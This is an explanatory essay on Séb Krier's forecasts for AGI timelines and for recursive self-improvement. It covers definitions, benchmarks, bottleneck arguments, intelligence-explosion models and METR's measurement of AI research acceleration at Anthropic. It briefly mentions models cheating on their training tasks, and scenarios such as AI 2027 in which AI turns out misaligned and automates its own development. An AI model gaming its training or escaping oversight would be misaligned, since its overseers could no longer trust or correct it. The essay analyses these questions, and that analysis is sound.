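# Séb Krier on when AGI will arrive and how fast it will change the economy

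## Who Krier is and what he means by AGI

Séb Krier is a lawyer turned policy specialist at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. He often writes and speaks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with the breadth of ability that people have. Much of that work concerns when AGI will arrive and how fast it will change the economy. Krier expects models to keep improving quickly and economic growth to speed up. But in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter Technologik, he doubts that the wider economy will grow explosively this decade. Some forecasters, by contrast, expect AI systems to begin improving themselves and to remake the economy within a few years.

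Krier practised at international law firms before joining the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence in 2018, according to *Sebastien Krier (Seb)*, his profile at MATS, a research training programme where he is a mentor. He started at the Office as a policy adviser, according to the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust (JRCT), and rose to head of regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Séb Krier* says he led the world's first comprehensive review of AI in the public sector. The UK government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* confirms that the review took place, dates it to November 2018 to April 2019, and credits it jointly to the Government Digital Service and the Office for AI. The claims that he led the review and that it was the world's first rest on the Knight profile, and speakers usually supply such profiles themselves.

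After a period at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Centre, Krier moved to DeepMind, where the Foresight Institute's profile *Séb Krier* lists him as Frontier Policy Development Lead. He describes the job as research, memos to executives and a lot of coordination, on matters such as the legal liability of AI agents, with a horizon of about five years. He keeps his public writing almost entirely separate from this work and speaks in a personal capacity, so his forecasts are not DeepMind's. His inside view of a frontier laboratory and his salary from it are both relevant to judging those forecasts.

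### The record

The signed essays deserve the most weight because Krier had time to choose his words, and for *Musings* he thanks eight people for discussion and feedback. The other long essay used here, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, was a guest post for the Cosmos Institute. It is mainly about how AI agents could settle disputes between neighbours and discusses the shape of AGI only in passing. Krier also wrote *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) with four others at DeepMind. That paper describes AGI in more detail than he does anywhere alone, but it presents its picture as a hypothesis that needs "serious consideration", and Krier may not personally expect everything it describes.

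The widest-ranging source is *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, a long interview from mid-2026 on Justified Posteriors, a podcast hosted by the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin. It is valuable because the hosts raise objections and push him to say what would change his mind. But he was thinking aloud, and the transcript has plain errors (it renders the coding tool Claude Code as "Cloud Code"), so the exact wording is weak evidence of his views.

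His posts on X are good evidence of what he thought on a given day but weaker evidence of a settled position. He introduced one post from September 2025 as "a few hot and uncertain takes". Other people's reports of what he told them are the weakest evidence, because a number repeated secondhand easily loses the conditions he attached to it.

### A definition by capability

When Fradkin asked him what AGI is, Krier began with the definitions he dislikes, many of which tie AGI to its effects on society or the economy. He objects that such definitions make the answer depend on outside facts, such as the law, even though the question is about the machine. For example, if AGI exists only once AI does some large share of paid work, a country that bans a model from offices could lack AGI while a neighbour with the same model has it.

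He finds it equally odd to ask whether an AI can make a million dollars, because most people never do. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, thinks the test could also be too easy. Legg points out in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, that a trading algorithm might make the money and be unable to do anything else.

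Krier prefers Legg's own definition, which is based on what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone puts it to use. Legg calls the lowest level "minimal AGI", an agent that can do at least the cognitive work people typically can. The next level, "full AGI", covers everything human minds have achieved, including new physics and great symphonies. The level above that is superintelligence, which Legg admits he has never managed to define well. Krier likes minimal AGI because it sets the bar neither too low nor too high.

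Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. First, the system attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure rules it out. If it passes, a team with full access to its inner workings gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do but the system cannot. If the team finds none, Legg would for practical purposes call the system AGI.

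Krier's definition is looser than Legg's, which allows no failures. In the interview he spoke of a system that does *most* of the standard cognitive tasks people do. *Distributional AGI Safety* uses stricter wording, "any task that humans can routinely perform". The difference between "most" and "any" may add several years to a forecast, because the last few weaknesses of a technology can take a long time to fix. Krier has not said which standard he holds to. He denies that AGI already exists because people can do many things that current systems do badly, and that reason fits either standard.

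Other researchers have tried to put numbers on "typical". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) split cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and learning. They propose ranking an AI system on each faculty against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They warn that a system below the human median on even one faculty will probably struggle with some real-world work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult and gives each a single percentage score. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, with long-term memory storage a critical weakness. A single percentage shows the speed of progress well, but under Legg's rule a system at 57% and one at 95% would both fall short of AGI.

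There is still a fair case for defining AGI by its economic effects. Those effects are what workers and governments care about, and a model that does well on tests can do poorly in an office. Burnell and colleagues accept that cognitive tests can't replace trials in the workflows where a system will be used. Krier's implicit answer is to treat the economic effects as a separate question with its own evidence.

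### The gaps he named, against the systems of late 2026

Krier judged in mid-2026 that "we're not exactly there yet." He named learning over time, operating ordinary software and inventing new concepts as weaknesses. Inventing new concepts is harder to test, and it matters mostly for whether AI can drive its own progress.

His example for learning was a new employee, who is of little use on the first day and becomes more valuable over the following months. Legg had used nearly the same example on DeepMind's podcast half a year earlier, so the two probably did not arrive at this point independently. Researchers call this ability continual learning, and ordinary language models lack it. Training fixes the numerical weights that hold a model's knowledge, so the model does not change as people use it, and whatever it picks up during a job is lost at the end unless something outside the model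 stores it.

In late 2026, AI agents accumulate knowledge mainly through notes, wikis and written skill files, according to Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026). Engram is a start-up working on continual learning, so it has an interest in the matter. It gave models a fixed set of good notes and trained them, by trial and reward, to use those notes. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points across its benchmarks, and the trained models beat frontier models that had the same notes. The gain is sizeable, but it came from a separate round of training that Engram's researchers set up, which a new employee would not need.

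The most direct test is *Continual Learning Bench*, which Parth Asawa, Christopher Glaze and colleagues presented in 2026. A system works through a series of tasks that share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent in a game, and the researchers measure how much its earlier experience helps. Their "gain" score separates what the system learned from what the underlying model could already do. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, an online guide to the research, reports that keeping earlier work in the model's context, the text it can see while working, beat purpose-built memory products. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, the top system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its earlier work in context, had an average gain of 0.241 and an average reward of 0.196. So the systems do learn something from experience. But the leading entries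 ran on models that are several releases old by December 2026, and Burnell and colleagues list learning among the faculties with large gaps in the available tests. Krier's first gap seems to have narrowed but not closed, though the evidence is thin.

The second gap has closed faster. Krier said that many systems were not very good at using software through its graphical interface. The standard test of this, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks on a live desktop computer, from spreadsheets to creative applications. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* gives the human score as 72.4%, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% by August 2026, working from the screen alone. Krier's remark no longer holds as a general statement about short desktop tasks.

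OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, tests longer jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%. The Astra and Fable scores both include credit for partly finished work. Under strict grading, Fable 5.1 scored 41.7%. Anthropic had also altered some of the tasks and the grading, so its results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. An assistant that does most of a job but finishes it less than half the time still needs someone to check its work.

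Krier's own example was music. He thought an agent told to open music production software and make a track would generally struggle. Wang and Li (2026) came close to testing this in *TOMORI*. They built an agent that mixes recordings in REAPER, a professional audio program, and ran three models on 110 edits, each with three forms of instruction, for 990 cases in total. With explicit instructions, the agents' edits closely matched the reference versions. When the request only described a sound, as a musician might, the match was weaker and the audio improved less. Prompting the agents to measure the audio produced no clear overall benefit in 28 of these vaguer cases.

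TOMORI's agents write code and receive everything back as text, so they don't click through menus or hear the result. Mixing a recording is also a smaller job than composing one. Even so, the experiment points to a different difficulty from the one Krier identified. Agents can now operate the program, but they are still poor at working out which edits would produce the sound someone has in mind.

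### An ecosystem with no single day of arrival

Krier thinks AGI will be many systems rather than one machine, though he was once more sympathetic to the idea of AI as something like a separate species. In the September 2025 post, which the blog New Savanna excerpted, he wrote that AGI "will likely be a distributed ecosystem of different models", with many firms and governments each making their own. Two months later he described it as a collection of systems, models and products that works much like markets and bureaucracies, and said it would not be a discrete moment in time. The full post is in New Savanna's *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025).

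His main argument is that running the most general model on every small task wastes money, so firms will compress large models, specialise them and send each job to the cheapest system that can do it well. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* he compares speaking of AGI as one entity to speaking of "Finance" as a single thing. He does not deny that individual agents will become extremely capable, but he claims that most work will not go through a single agent.

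Tomašev and colleagues call the result "patchwork AGI" and illustrate it with a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. A coordinating agent hands out the jobs and assembles the answer. None of the four could have written the report alone. A network that can do this across enough kinds of work has general intelligence as a whole, though none of its agents does.

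Two things count against the picture. Its authors concede that frontier models may become much cheaper, which would weaken the case for specialist models, although they expect custom models to stay slightly cheaper. Also, the open marketplace in which models would bid for jobs did not exist in mid-2026. Fradkin reminded Krier of this, and Krier agreed that much of it had yet to be built.

The ecosystem view is also hard to reconcile with Krier's objection to economic definitions. Tomašev and colleagues write that the timing of patchwork AGI depends on the economics of adoption as well as on technical feasibility. If connecting agents to real work stays expensive, the network stays sparse and general intelligence comes later. A government that banned such agents would then delay or prevent AGI, and Krier wanted to avoid making AGI depend on outside facts like this. Separating what AGI *is*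 from what causes it partly answers the problem, since the standard is still what the network can do and adoption is only one of the causes. But a network hardly exists until it is used, unlike a single model, which keeps its abilities while it sits unused in a laboratory.

Both choices change what a date for AGI means. Legg remarks that people who disagree about timelines are often using different definitions, and sometimes expect the same events. If AGI is defined by capability, it can arrive years before it shows up in growth figures, because the technology still has to spread into everyday use, a process called diffusion. Legg thinks minimal AGI need not transform much by itself, since it would match a typical person rather than an Einstein. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal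 AGI"*, so two people who both define AGI by capability can give dates that far apart if one means minimal AGI and the other means full AGI. Krier can therefore expect AGI fairly soon and explosive economic growth much later, or not at all, without contradicting himself.

AGI that emerges from an ecosystem of agents would be hard to date. Legg's two-stage test requires a single system to examine, not a network that gains and loses members every day. Tomašev and colleagues write that patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival". They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects, and tracking how fast that range grows. On this view, a year given for AGI stands for a period of gradual growth, and two careful observers could date its arrival several years apart using the same data.

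## The dates he has given and how his expectations changed

Krier does not appear to have named a year for AGI as he defines it. He has given several ranges, all given in 2026 and each for something slightly different. The closest to a date for AGI is "5-10 years", which also needs the most interpretation.

### What he expects in five to ten years

The figure comes from *The Cyborg Era*, an essay about human jobs in the period when people and AI together still produce more than AI alone. According to *Séb Krier — a persona analysis*, an anonymous online profile, the essay appeared on 8 January 2026 in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter. An anonymous profile is a weak source for a date, but if the essay came out a few weeks earlier, any range counted from it would move by a year at most.

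Krier writes that "we get there eventually", but that it takes longer than AI bulls typically expect: "I think 5-10 years personally". He doesn't define "there". Just before this, he describes AI progress as rapid but jagged, and denies that a single agent will suddenly appear that can perfectly do everything a human does. So "there" could mean an AI with the full range of human abilities, in which case the 5-10 years would be a forecast of a more demanding kind of AGI than the one he prefers.

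But Krier's reasons for the delay suggest a broader idea of AGI. He mentions robotics and other physical bottlenecks, the need for products that suit local conditions and laws, and the work of organising all this intelligence so that it produces something of value. These would delay AI that has to take over a person's job in an ordinary firm, but not a model that only had to pass cognitive tests in a laboratory. Krier also says that no "drop in worker" will transform the economy overnight, though he adds that people shouldn't completely dismiss the possibility.

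Krier, then, most likely expects AI to be able to do most people's work in practice, with the necessary products and procedures around it, between 2031 and 2036. If so, AGI in his sense should arrive by about 2036, and quite possibly before 2031, because AI can't fill jobs across the economy until it can do the thinking those jobs require. Krier has not drawn this inference himself.

### How long people stay useful

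Krier also expects the cyborg era "to last a long time". He names four conditions for its end: AI so superior that a human only gets in the way, abundant computing power, no remaining bottlenecks, and no demand for anything human. A blogger who reviewed the essay asked him what "a long time" meant, and reports that he expects the era to last roughly another 10 to 20 years, which would put its end between about 2036 and 2046.

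The figure of 10 to 20 years is secondhand, and it doesn't fit well with the four conditions. If demand for human work must fall to zero, the era might never end, since people still follow human chess tournaments decades after programs began beating the best players. The blogger also objected to that condition, saying it goes too far and could mislead readers about how long the era will last. The figure makes more sense as Krier's guess at how long people will keep adding something to a wide range of work.

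The two ranges are compatible. AI may be able to do a job by 2033, for example, but still do it better with a person involved for some years after that.

### When growth speeds up

Krier's forecasts about the economy are easier to date. In his Technologik essay, he is "sceptical" that better models will produce a super-exponential takeoff in the wider economy "within the current decade". In super-exponential growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Ordinary exponential growth has a constant rate, and at 3% a year an economy doubles about every 23 years. Krier would still be right if growth jumped from 3% to 10% a year, which would double the economy about every seven years, and then stayed there.

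His doubt also covered less than five years, since the decade ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts. He does not rule out a takeoff after that. In the same essay he writes about what will happen "when this super-exponential flywheel eventually spins up", and says that the world may be heading towards very high growth.

He has said less about the 2030s. He told Benzell and Fradkin that "in 10 years" he expects economic growth to have accelerated and technology generally to be spreading faster. He certainly doesn't expect AI to take as long to spread as electricity did. But he gave no growth rate, so he could mean one extra percentage point of growth or ten.

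### Smaller forecasts

Krier's most specific predictions are about small tasks. In the interview he said he could easily see an agent managing someone's calendar "in the next couple of years". It would identify the important meetings, move the others, and arrange a convenient place with the other person's agent. He gives no date for his larger idea, in which agents bargain on people's behalf over matters such as a neighbour's noisy party. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he hadn't really thought about its timeline and had meant it as an aspiration. A noise scheme would take longer than a calendar agent because a city council would have to adopt it and residents would have to accept it. Using agents to run democracy at scale would take "a long time".

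His dates for research and robots are similarly vague. The Technologik essay predicts much better robots "in the coming years" and predicts that "in the coming decade" AI will help find new abstractions and new designs for AI systems, at first through researchers working with increasingly capable agents. In general, he gives nearer dates for things one company can build and one customer can start using, and later dates or none for anything that needs public institutions to change.

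| Source | What Krier expects | His words | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzell and Fradkin, mid-2026 | Agents that manage a calendar well | "next couple of years" | By about 2028 |
| Technologik, 2026 | No super-exponential takeoff in the wider economy | "within the current decade" | To the end of 2029 or 2030 |
| *The Cyborg Era*, January 2026 | AI able to do most people's work in practice (the likeliest reading) | "5-10 years" | 2031–2036 |
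| Technologik, 2026 | New approaches to AI, found by researchers and AI together | "in the coming decade" | By about 2036 |
| Benzell and Fradkin, mid-2026 | Faster growth and faster spread of technology | "in 10 years" | By about 2036 |
| His answer to a reviewer, early 2026 | End of the cyborg era | 10 to 20 years (reported) | 2036–2046 |

Krier gives no probability for any of these dates. "5-10 years" might be a range he is nearly sure of, or just the one he finds most likely. If AI still couldn't do most people's work in 2037, his forecast would be a serious error under the first reading and a fairly ordinary one under the second.

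### What he says other people expect

While suggesting topics for economists to work on, Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that "a lot of the field" thinks AGI will arrive in the next five to ten years. The same numbers appear in *The Cyborg Era*, but here he was reporting what other people believe, and he did not say whether he agreed. He wanted economists to work out what AGI on that timeline would mean for taxation, and for countries that depend on work such as call centres, instead of assuming that AI will stay limited. He probably doesn't think the range is absurd, since he was asking people to plan around it.

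He expects slower progress than the most bullish forecasters. In the interview, Fradkin raised *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development and transforms the world within a few years. Krier, speaking from memory, said it assumes a lot of progress in robotics, which he thinks is "a bit further away", and that he is unsure about its assumption that the AI turns out misaligned. But he said much of his disagreement was about speed. He expects many of the same developments, only "a little bit more elongated".

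### What has changed since 2017

Krier's earliest known dated forecast is from January 2026. Everything in the table is from that same year, so the record does not show whether his timeline has changed. Many people in AI shortened their timelines after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Krier may have done so too, or his timeline may have stayed about the same.

The record does show two other changes. The first concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Krier read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2016 or 2017, and it was part of the reason he left his job as a lawyer. He told Benzell and Fradkin that people worried then that nobody could express complicated human values mathematically, so a robot told to clean a room might put the baby in the bin. He said those intuitions came largely from systems trained to pursue a single goal in simple games. Language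 models turned out to be fairly good at following what people mean, and he now thinks alignment is on a much better track than he would have guessed a decade ago. He still sees problems, such as models that find ways to cheat on the tasks used to train them.

He also moved away from the picture of AI as a separate species. In September 2025 he still called it "not impossible", but by November, in the post that New Savanna reprinted, he called it neither correct nor helpful. He said in that post that he had been making the point "for a while now", so he probably changed his mind before September.

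Neither of these changes his dates, but his view of alignment does affect his forecasts. His economic argument in the Technologik essay assumes that AI systems will broadly follow instructions, and he writes that as long as they do, "there are no runaway scenarios". If he came to doubt that assumption, he would also have to reconsider his skepticism about a sudden takeoff.

### What would change his mind

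Fradkin asked Krier what he would have to see to accept that self-improving AI was a more profound change than he had been suggesting, and Krier named two signs.

The first is a burst of invention by 2030, with AI producing "crazy" inventions in many fields other than "perhaps math and coding", and businesses adopting AI extremely fast and changing how they operate. Both would have to happen. But Krier immediately weakened the test by adding that he expects all of this "to some degree", and he set no threshold for how many fields or how much adoption would count. Earlier in the conversation, Fradkin had complained that people keep moving the goalposts on AI creativity because nobody has a benchmark for it, and Krier had partly agreed. The standard for "crazy" inventions could easily shift in the same way.

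The other sign is a shrinking research staff at the leading laboratories. Krier expects AI researchers' work to change, with more of them managing agents, but he would be surprised if a company such as Anthropic or DeepMind needed far fewer researchers and engineers while still producing "much, much better systems". He would then conclude that things were moving "a little bit faster" than he had expected.

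The transcript dates this to 2037, probably by mistake. He already expects faster growth by then, and may also expect AI to be able to do most people's work, so a smaller research staff would hardly show that things were moving faster than he thought. He may have said 2027, since Fradkin had just asked what he might see in that year, but only the recording could confirm it.

Outsiders can partly observe headcount, but it works better as evidence against Krier than for him. If a laboratory cut its research staff sharply and its models kept improving quickly, he would have good reason to think he had been wrong. Steady staff numbers would show much less, because he argues in *The Cyborg Era* that people are worth employing as long as they add even a little to what AI can do alone. A laboratory could therefore keep all its researchers while AI did nearly all the research.

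## Whether AI that improves AI will cause a sudden jump

Once AI does most of the research at a laboratory, each new model can help build the next one, which may then build its own successor faster. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The most abrupt version is called a "hard takeoff". Krier reminded Benzell and Fradkin that the term originally meant a change within hours or days, which even *AI 2027* does not predict.

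Krier notes in his Technologik essay that researchers already use AI to help build AI, by filtering training data, writing code and setting up experiments. He expects a given gain in capability to take less and less time. But he doesn't think it is obvious that an explosion has begun, because the same facts fit a continuation of the AI-assisted development of the past few years. He expects four things to hold back this feedback loop: the cost of computing power, the steps that still need people, the need to turn capability into products, and diminishing returns.

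### Money, products and the last 5%

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, however little human labour goes into it. Investors have covered the laboratories' losses so far, but Krier argues that revenue must eventually justify the spending. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said he couldn't buy $1 trillion of computing power for 2027, even though part of him wondered whether growth would stay at tenfold a year. If he bought that much and growth were only fivefold, Amodei said, the company would go bankrupt.

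Products matter partly because they bring in this revenue. Krier adds that customers' use provides data for improving the models and shows developers where a model is strong or weak. A laboratory that released nothing would lose all of that, but it could still use its best models for its own research. The need for products therefore limits how long the loop can be funded more than how fast it can run next year.

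The human steps limit speed directly. Krier argues that even if AI does 95% of the work, the last 5% can set the pace for the whole. It might consist of taste, creativity, bureaucracy or anything else that needs human time. He gives no calculation, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that building a model takes 100 days, of which AI can take over 95 and people still need 5. If AI does its part ten times faster, the 95 days shrink to 9.5 and the whole job takes 14.5 days, about 6.9 times faster than before. If AI does its part instantly, the job still takes 5 days, a 20-fold gain. The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is:

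speed-up = 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/s)

Here *s* is how many times faster the automated part runs. Increasing *s* from 10 to 100 raises the total gain only from 6.9-fold to 16.8-fold.

Something similar already happens in ordinary software work. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms, in which coding agents significantly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software the firms shipped. A commenter on Thomas Kwa's post about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers calculated that if half of the original work isn't coding, and extra code can't replace it, faster coding can at most double the amount of code produced.

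The 95% argument is strong against a takeoff within days, but much weaker against a very fast one. A 20-fold gain would still fit two decades of progress at the old pace into one year. The limit also holds only if the human share stays at 5 days. If AI cut that to 2.5 days, the maximum gain would double to 40-fold.

Krier raises a version of this objection himself. Indian drug makers in the 1990s got around the slow research and development of Western firms by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes, and AI might likewise find a way of building models that skips the human steps. He answers that the Indian firms still needed years of trial, dealings with regulators and institutional change before they reshaped the industry. This answer fits medicines better than AI research, because a drug maker needs a regulator's approval to sell its product, while an AI laboratory can usually adopt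 a better training method as soon as its own experiments show that it works.

### Exploiting a paradigm and creating one

Krier also expects diminishing returns within any paradigm, meaning a basic approach such as training large neural networks on text. He suspects that current systems are especially good at exploiting an existing paradigm, above all where feedback is plentiful and clear, as when a program either runs or fails. He is less sure that they can create a new one by inventing abstractions and feeding them back into research. He grants that self-improvement might be the way out of a stalled paradigm, and says his wider argument doesn't depend on where the returns run out.

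New approaches can change the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers developed that approach, and if AI can't produce the next one, progress may still have to wait for people to do it.

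In the interview Krier illustrated the difference by asking whether a model that knew only classical music and West African drumming could come up with jazz, a test he had heard on a podcast. He could imagine it breaking the two down and combining the parts into something jazz-like, but he thought that was different from having the idea of jazz in the first place and deciding to stick with it. Benzell mentioned a similar test, in which a model trained only on texts from around 1900 has to arrive at Einstein's theories. Krier had played with a model trained on texts from around the 1930s, as he remembered it, and found it "pretty tricky" to get anything new out of it. Other people had apparently taught the same model to code from very few examples, but this impressed him less than he would have expected.

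Fradkin complained that these tests moved the goalposts, since a language model already writes a far more entertaining poem than a random person would. Krier conceded that he might be unfair, because once the old-text model could code, he had started to wonder whether it could invent a programming language. He also admitted that he was comparing AI with humanity as a whole, which has a shared culture to build on.

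Fradkin's complaint is fair, at least about the jazz test. Jazz grew out of African and European music, so a sceptic could dismiss almost any invention as recombination. The Einstein test is better because a physicist can check the answer, provided no later physics has leaked into the training data.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

A few months after the interview, AI began to solve some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In September about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October OpenAI published a method for multiplying n-digit whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). David Harvey wrote in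 a note that month that mathematicians had widely believed n log n to be the best possible. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that on 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly.

These results go well beyond rearranging textbook solutions, and the multiplication method overturned what experts believed. It is less clear that any of them needed a new concept. In each case people had already stated the question precisely, and even the exotic spheres are a kind of object that mathematicians had defined decades earlier. A computer or a mathematician could also check each step of the answers, so mathematics offers the plentiful, clear feedback that Krier thinks suits current systems.

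The origin of the Navier–Stokes method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents did not come up with the central idea themselves.

The best sign of a new concept is that other people use it on problems it was not made for. That usually takes years, and none of these proofs is more than three months old. They show that AI can get much more out of existing mathematics than Krier's examples suggested, but they provide little evidence yet about whether it can create a paradigm. The results don't contradict Krier, because he excluded mathematics and coding when he named the inventions that would change his mind, but that exclusion also makes his claim harder to test.

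### Whether AI needs new ideas to build its successor

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 455* that AI can probably take over AI research without creating new paradigms. Earlier in 2026, he gave a 60% or higher chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, meaning a frontier model that can train its own successor without help. He put the chance for 2027 at 30%.

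Clark agrees with Krier that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas. But he thinks the field needs such ideas only occasionally, as with the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Most of the time, researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. AI has become very good at this work. On a benchmark for reproducing published research from its code, the top score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

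The evidence was weaker on a harder task, refining small models to do well on a set of tests. The models that the best AI systems refined scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for those that human researchers refined.

Krier told Benzell and Fradkin he wasn't sure that the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was just "meat and potatoes" engineering that a machine could take over. He said this may be easy to say only in hindsight.

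The two disagree less than Clark's 60% suggests. Clark gave 2027 a lower chance because he thinks research needs some creativity, and he writes that failure by the end of 2028 would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current paradigm. His best mathematical example at the time was an attempt at about 700 problems that produced 13 solutions, one of them interesting. The results of autumn 2026 are far stronger, so by Clark's reasoning the chance should now be higher. But even a model that trained its successor on its own would need the same expensive computing power, and the training might still take months, so Clark could be right about 2028 without a takeoff in the original sense.

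### The models, and what Krier offers against them

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, and the research organisation Forethought have both tried to calculate how strong the loop would be. A commenter on Krier's essay called it "a bit unfair" to claim that people treat bottlenecks as secondary, because both groups had written whole reports on diminishing returns and limited computing power. The commenter thought the groups would say that, by their estimates, the loop would overcome both bottlenecks, but called the whole question very uncertain.

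Krier replied that he disagreed with some of their assumptions and put more weight on bottlenecks. By Krier's account, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had said that the team had thought about bottlenecks, but "not in a smart way", and had assumed they weren't huge. Krier added that he was not offering a better model. This leaves a gap in his case, because whether bottlenecks prevent an explosion depends on how large they are, which he does not estimate.

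A Forethought paper from August, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), supplies some of the missing mathematics. It starts from an equation that many models of the loop share:

dA/dt = k·Aʳ, with r = 1 + λ − β

In one version, *A* is the efficiency of AI, or how much research it can do with a fixed amount of computing power. The left side is how fast *A* grows, and *k* is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are equal, *r* is 1 and growth is exponential. If λ is even slightly larger than β, *r* is above 1 and *A* reaches infinity on a definite date. The paper calls this singular growth.

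That equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in rounds. Someone has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the rounds keep getting shorter. If computers double in speed after two years, and the faster machines then do the research for the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no round can take less than a month, at most 12 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* stays finite however large the gains become. Singular growth therefore requires the length of a round to fall towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. The paper calls this highly unlikely and predicts that growth will speed up for a time, settle at a faster exponential rate and eventually level off.

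This partly supports Krier against the most extreme forecasts, but most modellers never expected growth to actually become infinite and used the equation to describe one stretch of rapid growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also warns that a tenfold speed-up without an explosion would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

### Measurements from inside two laboratories

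The best measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, interviewed about 15 of its staff and examined internal data. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

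Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

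This fits Krier's expectation that each gain in capability would take less time, but counts against his view that structural bottlenecks push strongly the other way, at least in the short run. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

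METR's data also come largely from tasks with clear answers, so they don't test whether AI can create a new paradigm. The data can't show whether an intelligence explosion has begun, either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth over any limited period is consistent with several futures.

The same finding suggests that the bottlenecks are large. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments matter as much as labour, the pace of discovery grows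 only with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

A tenfold speed-up of the researchers may only double the pace of progress, and Krier is right that other inputs slow the loop a great deal. The 95% calculation limits the gain to 20-fold however much AI labour is added, but Cotra's square-root formula has no upper limit. Under her formula, a hundredfold increase in labour makes discovery ten times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it a hundred times faster, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Krier's case against an explosion is much stronger if some steps put a fixed limit on speed than if they only make each further gain harder to achieve. Cotra warns that if the current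 acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

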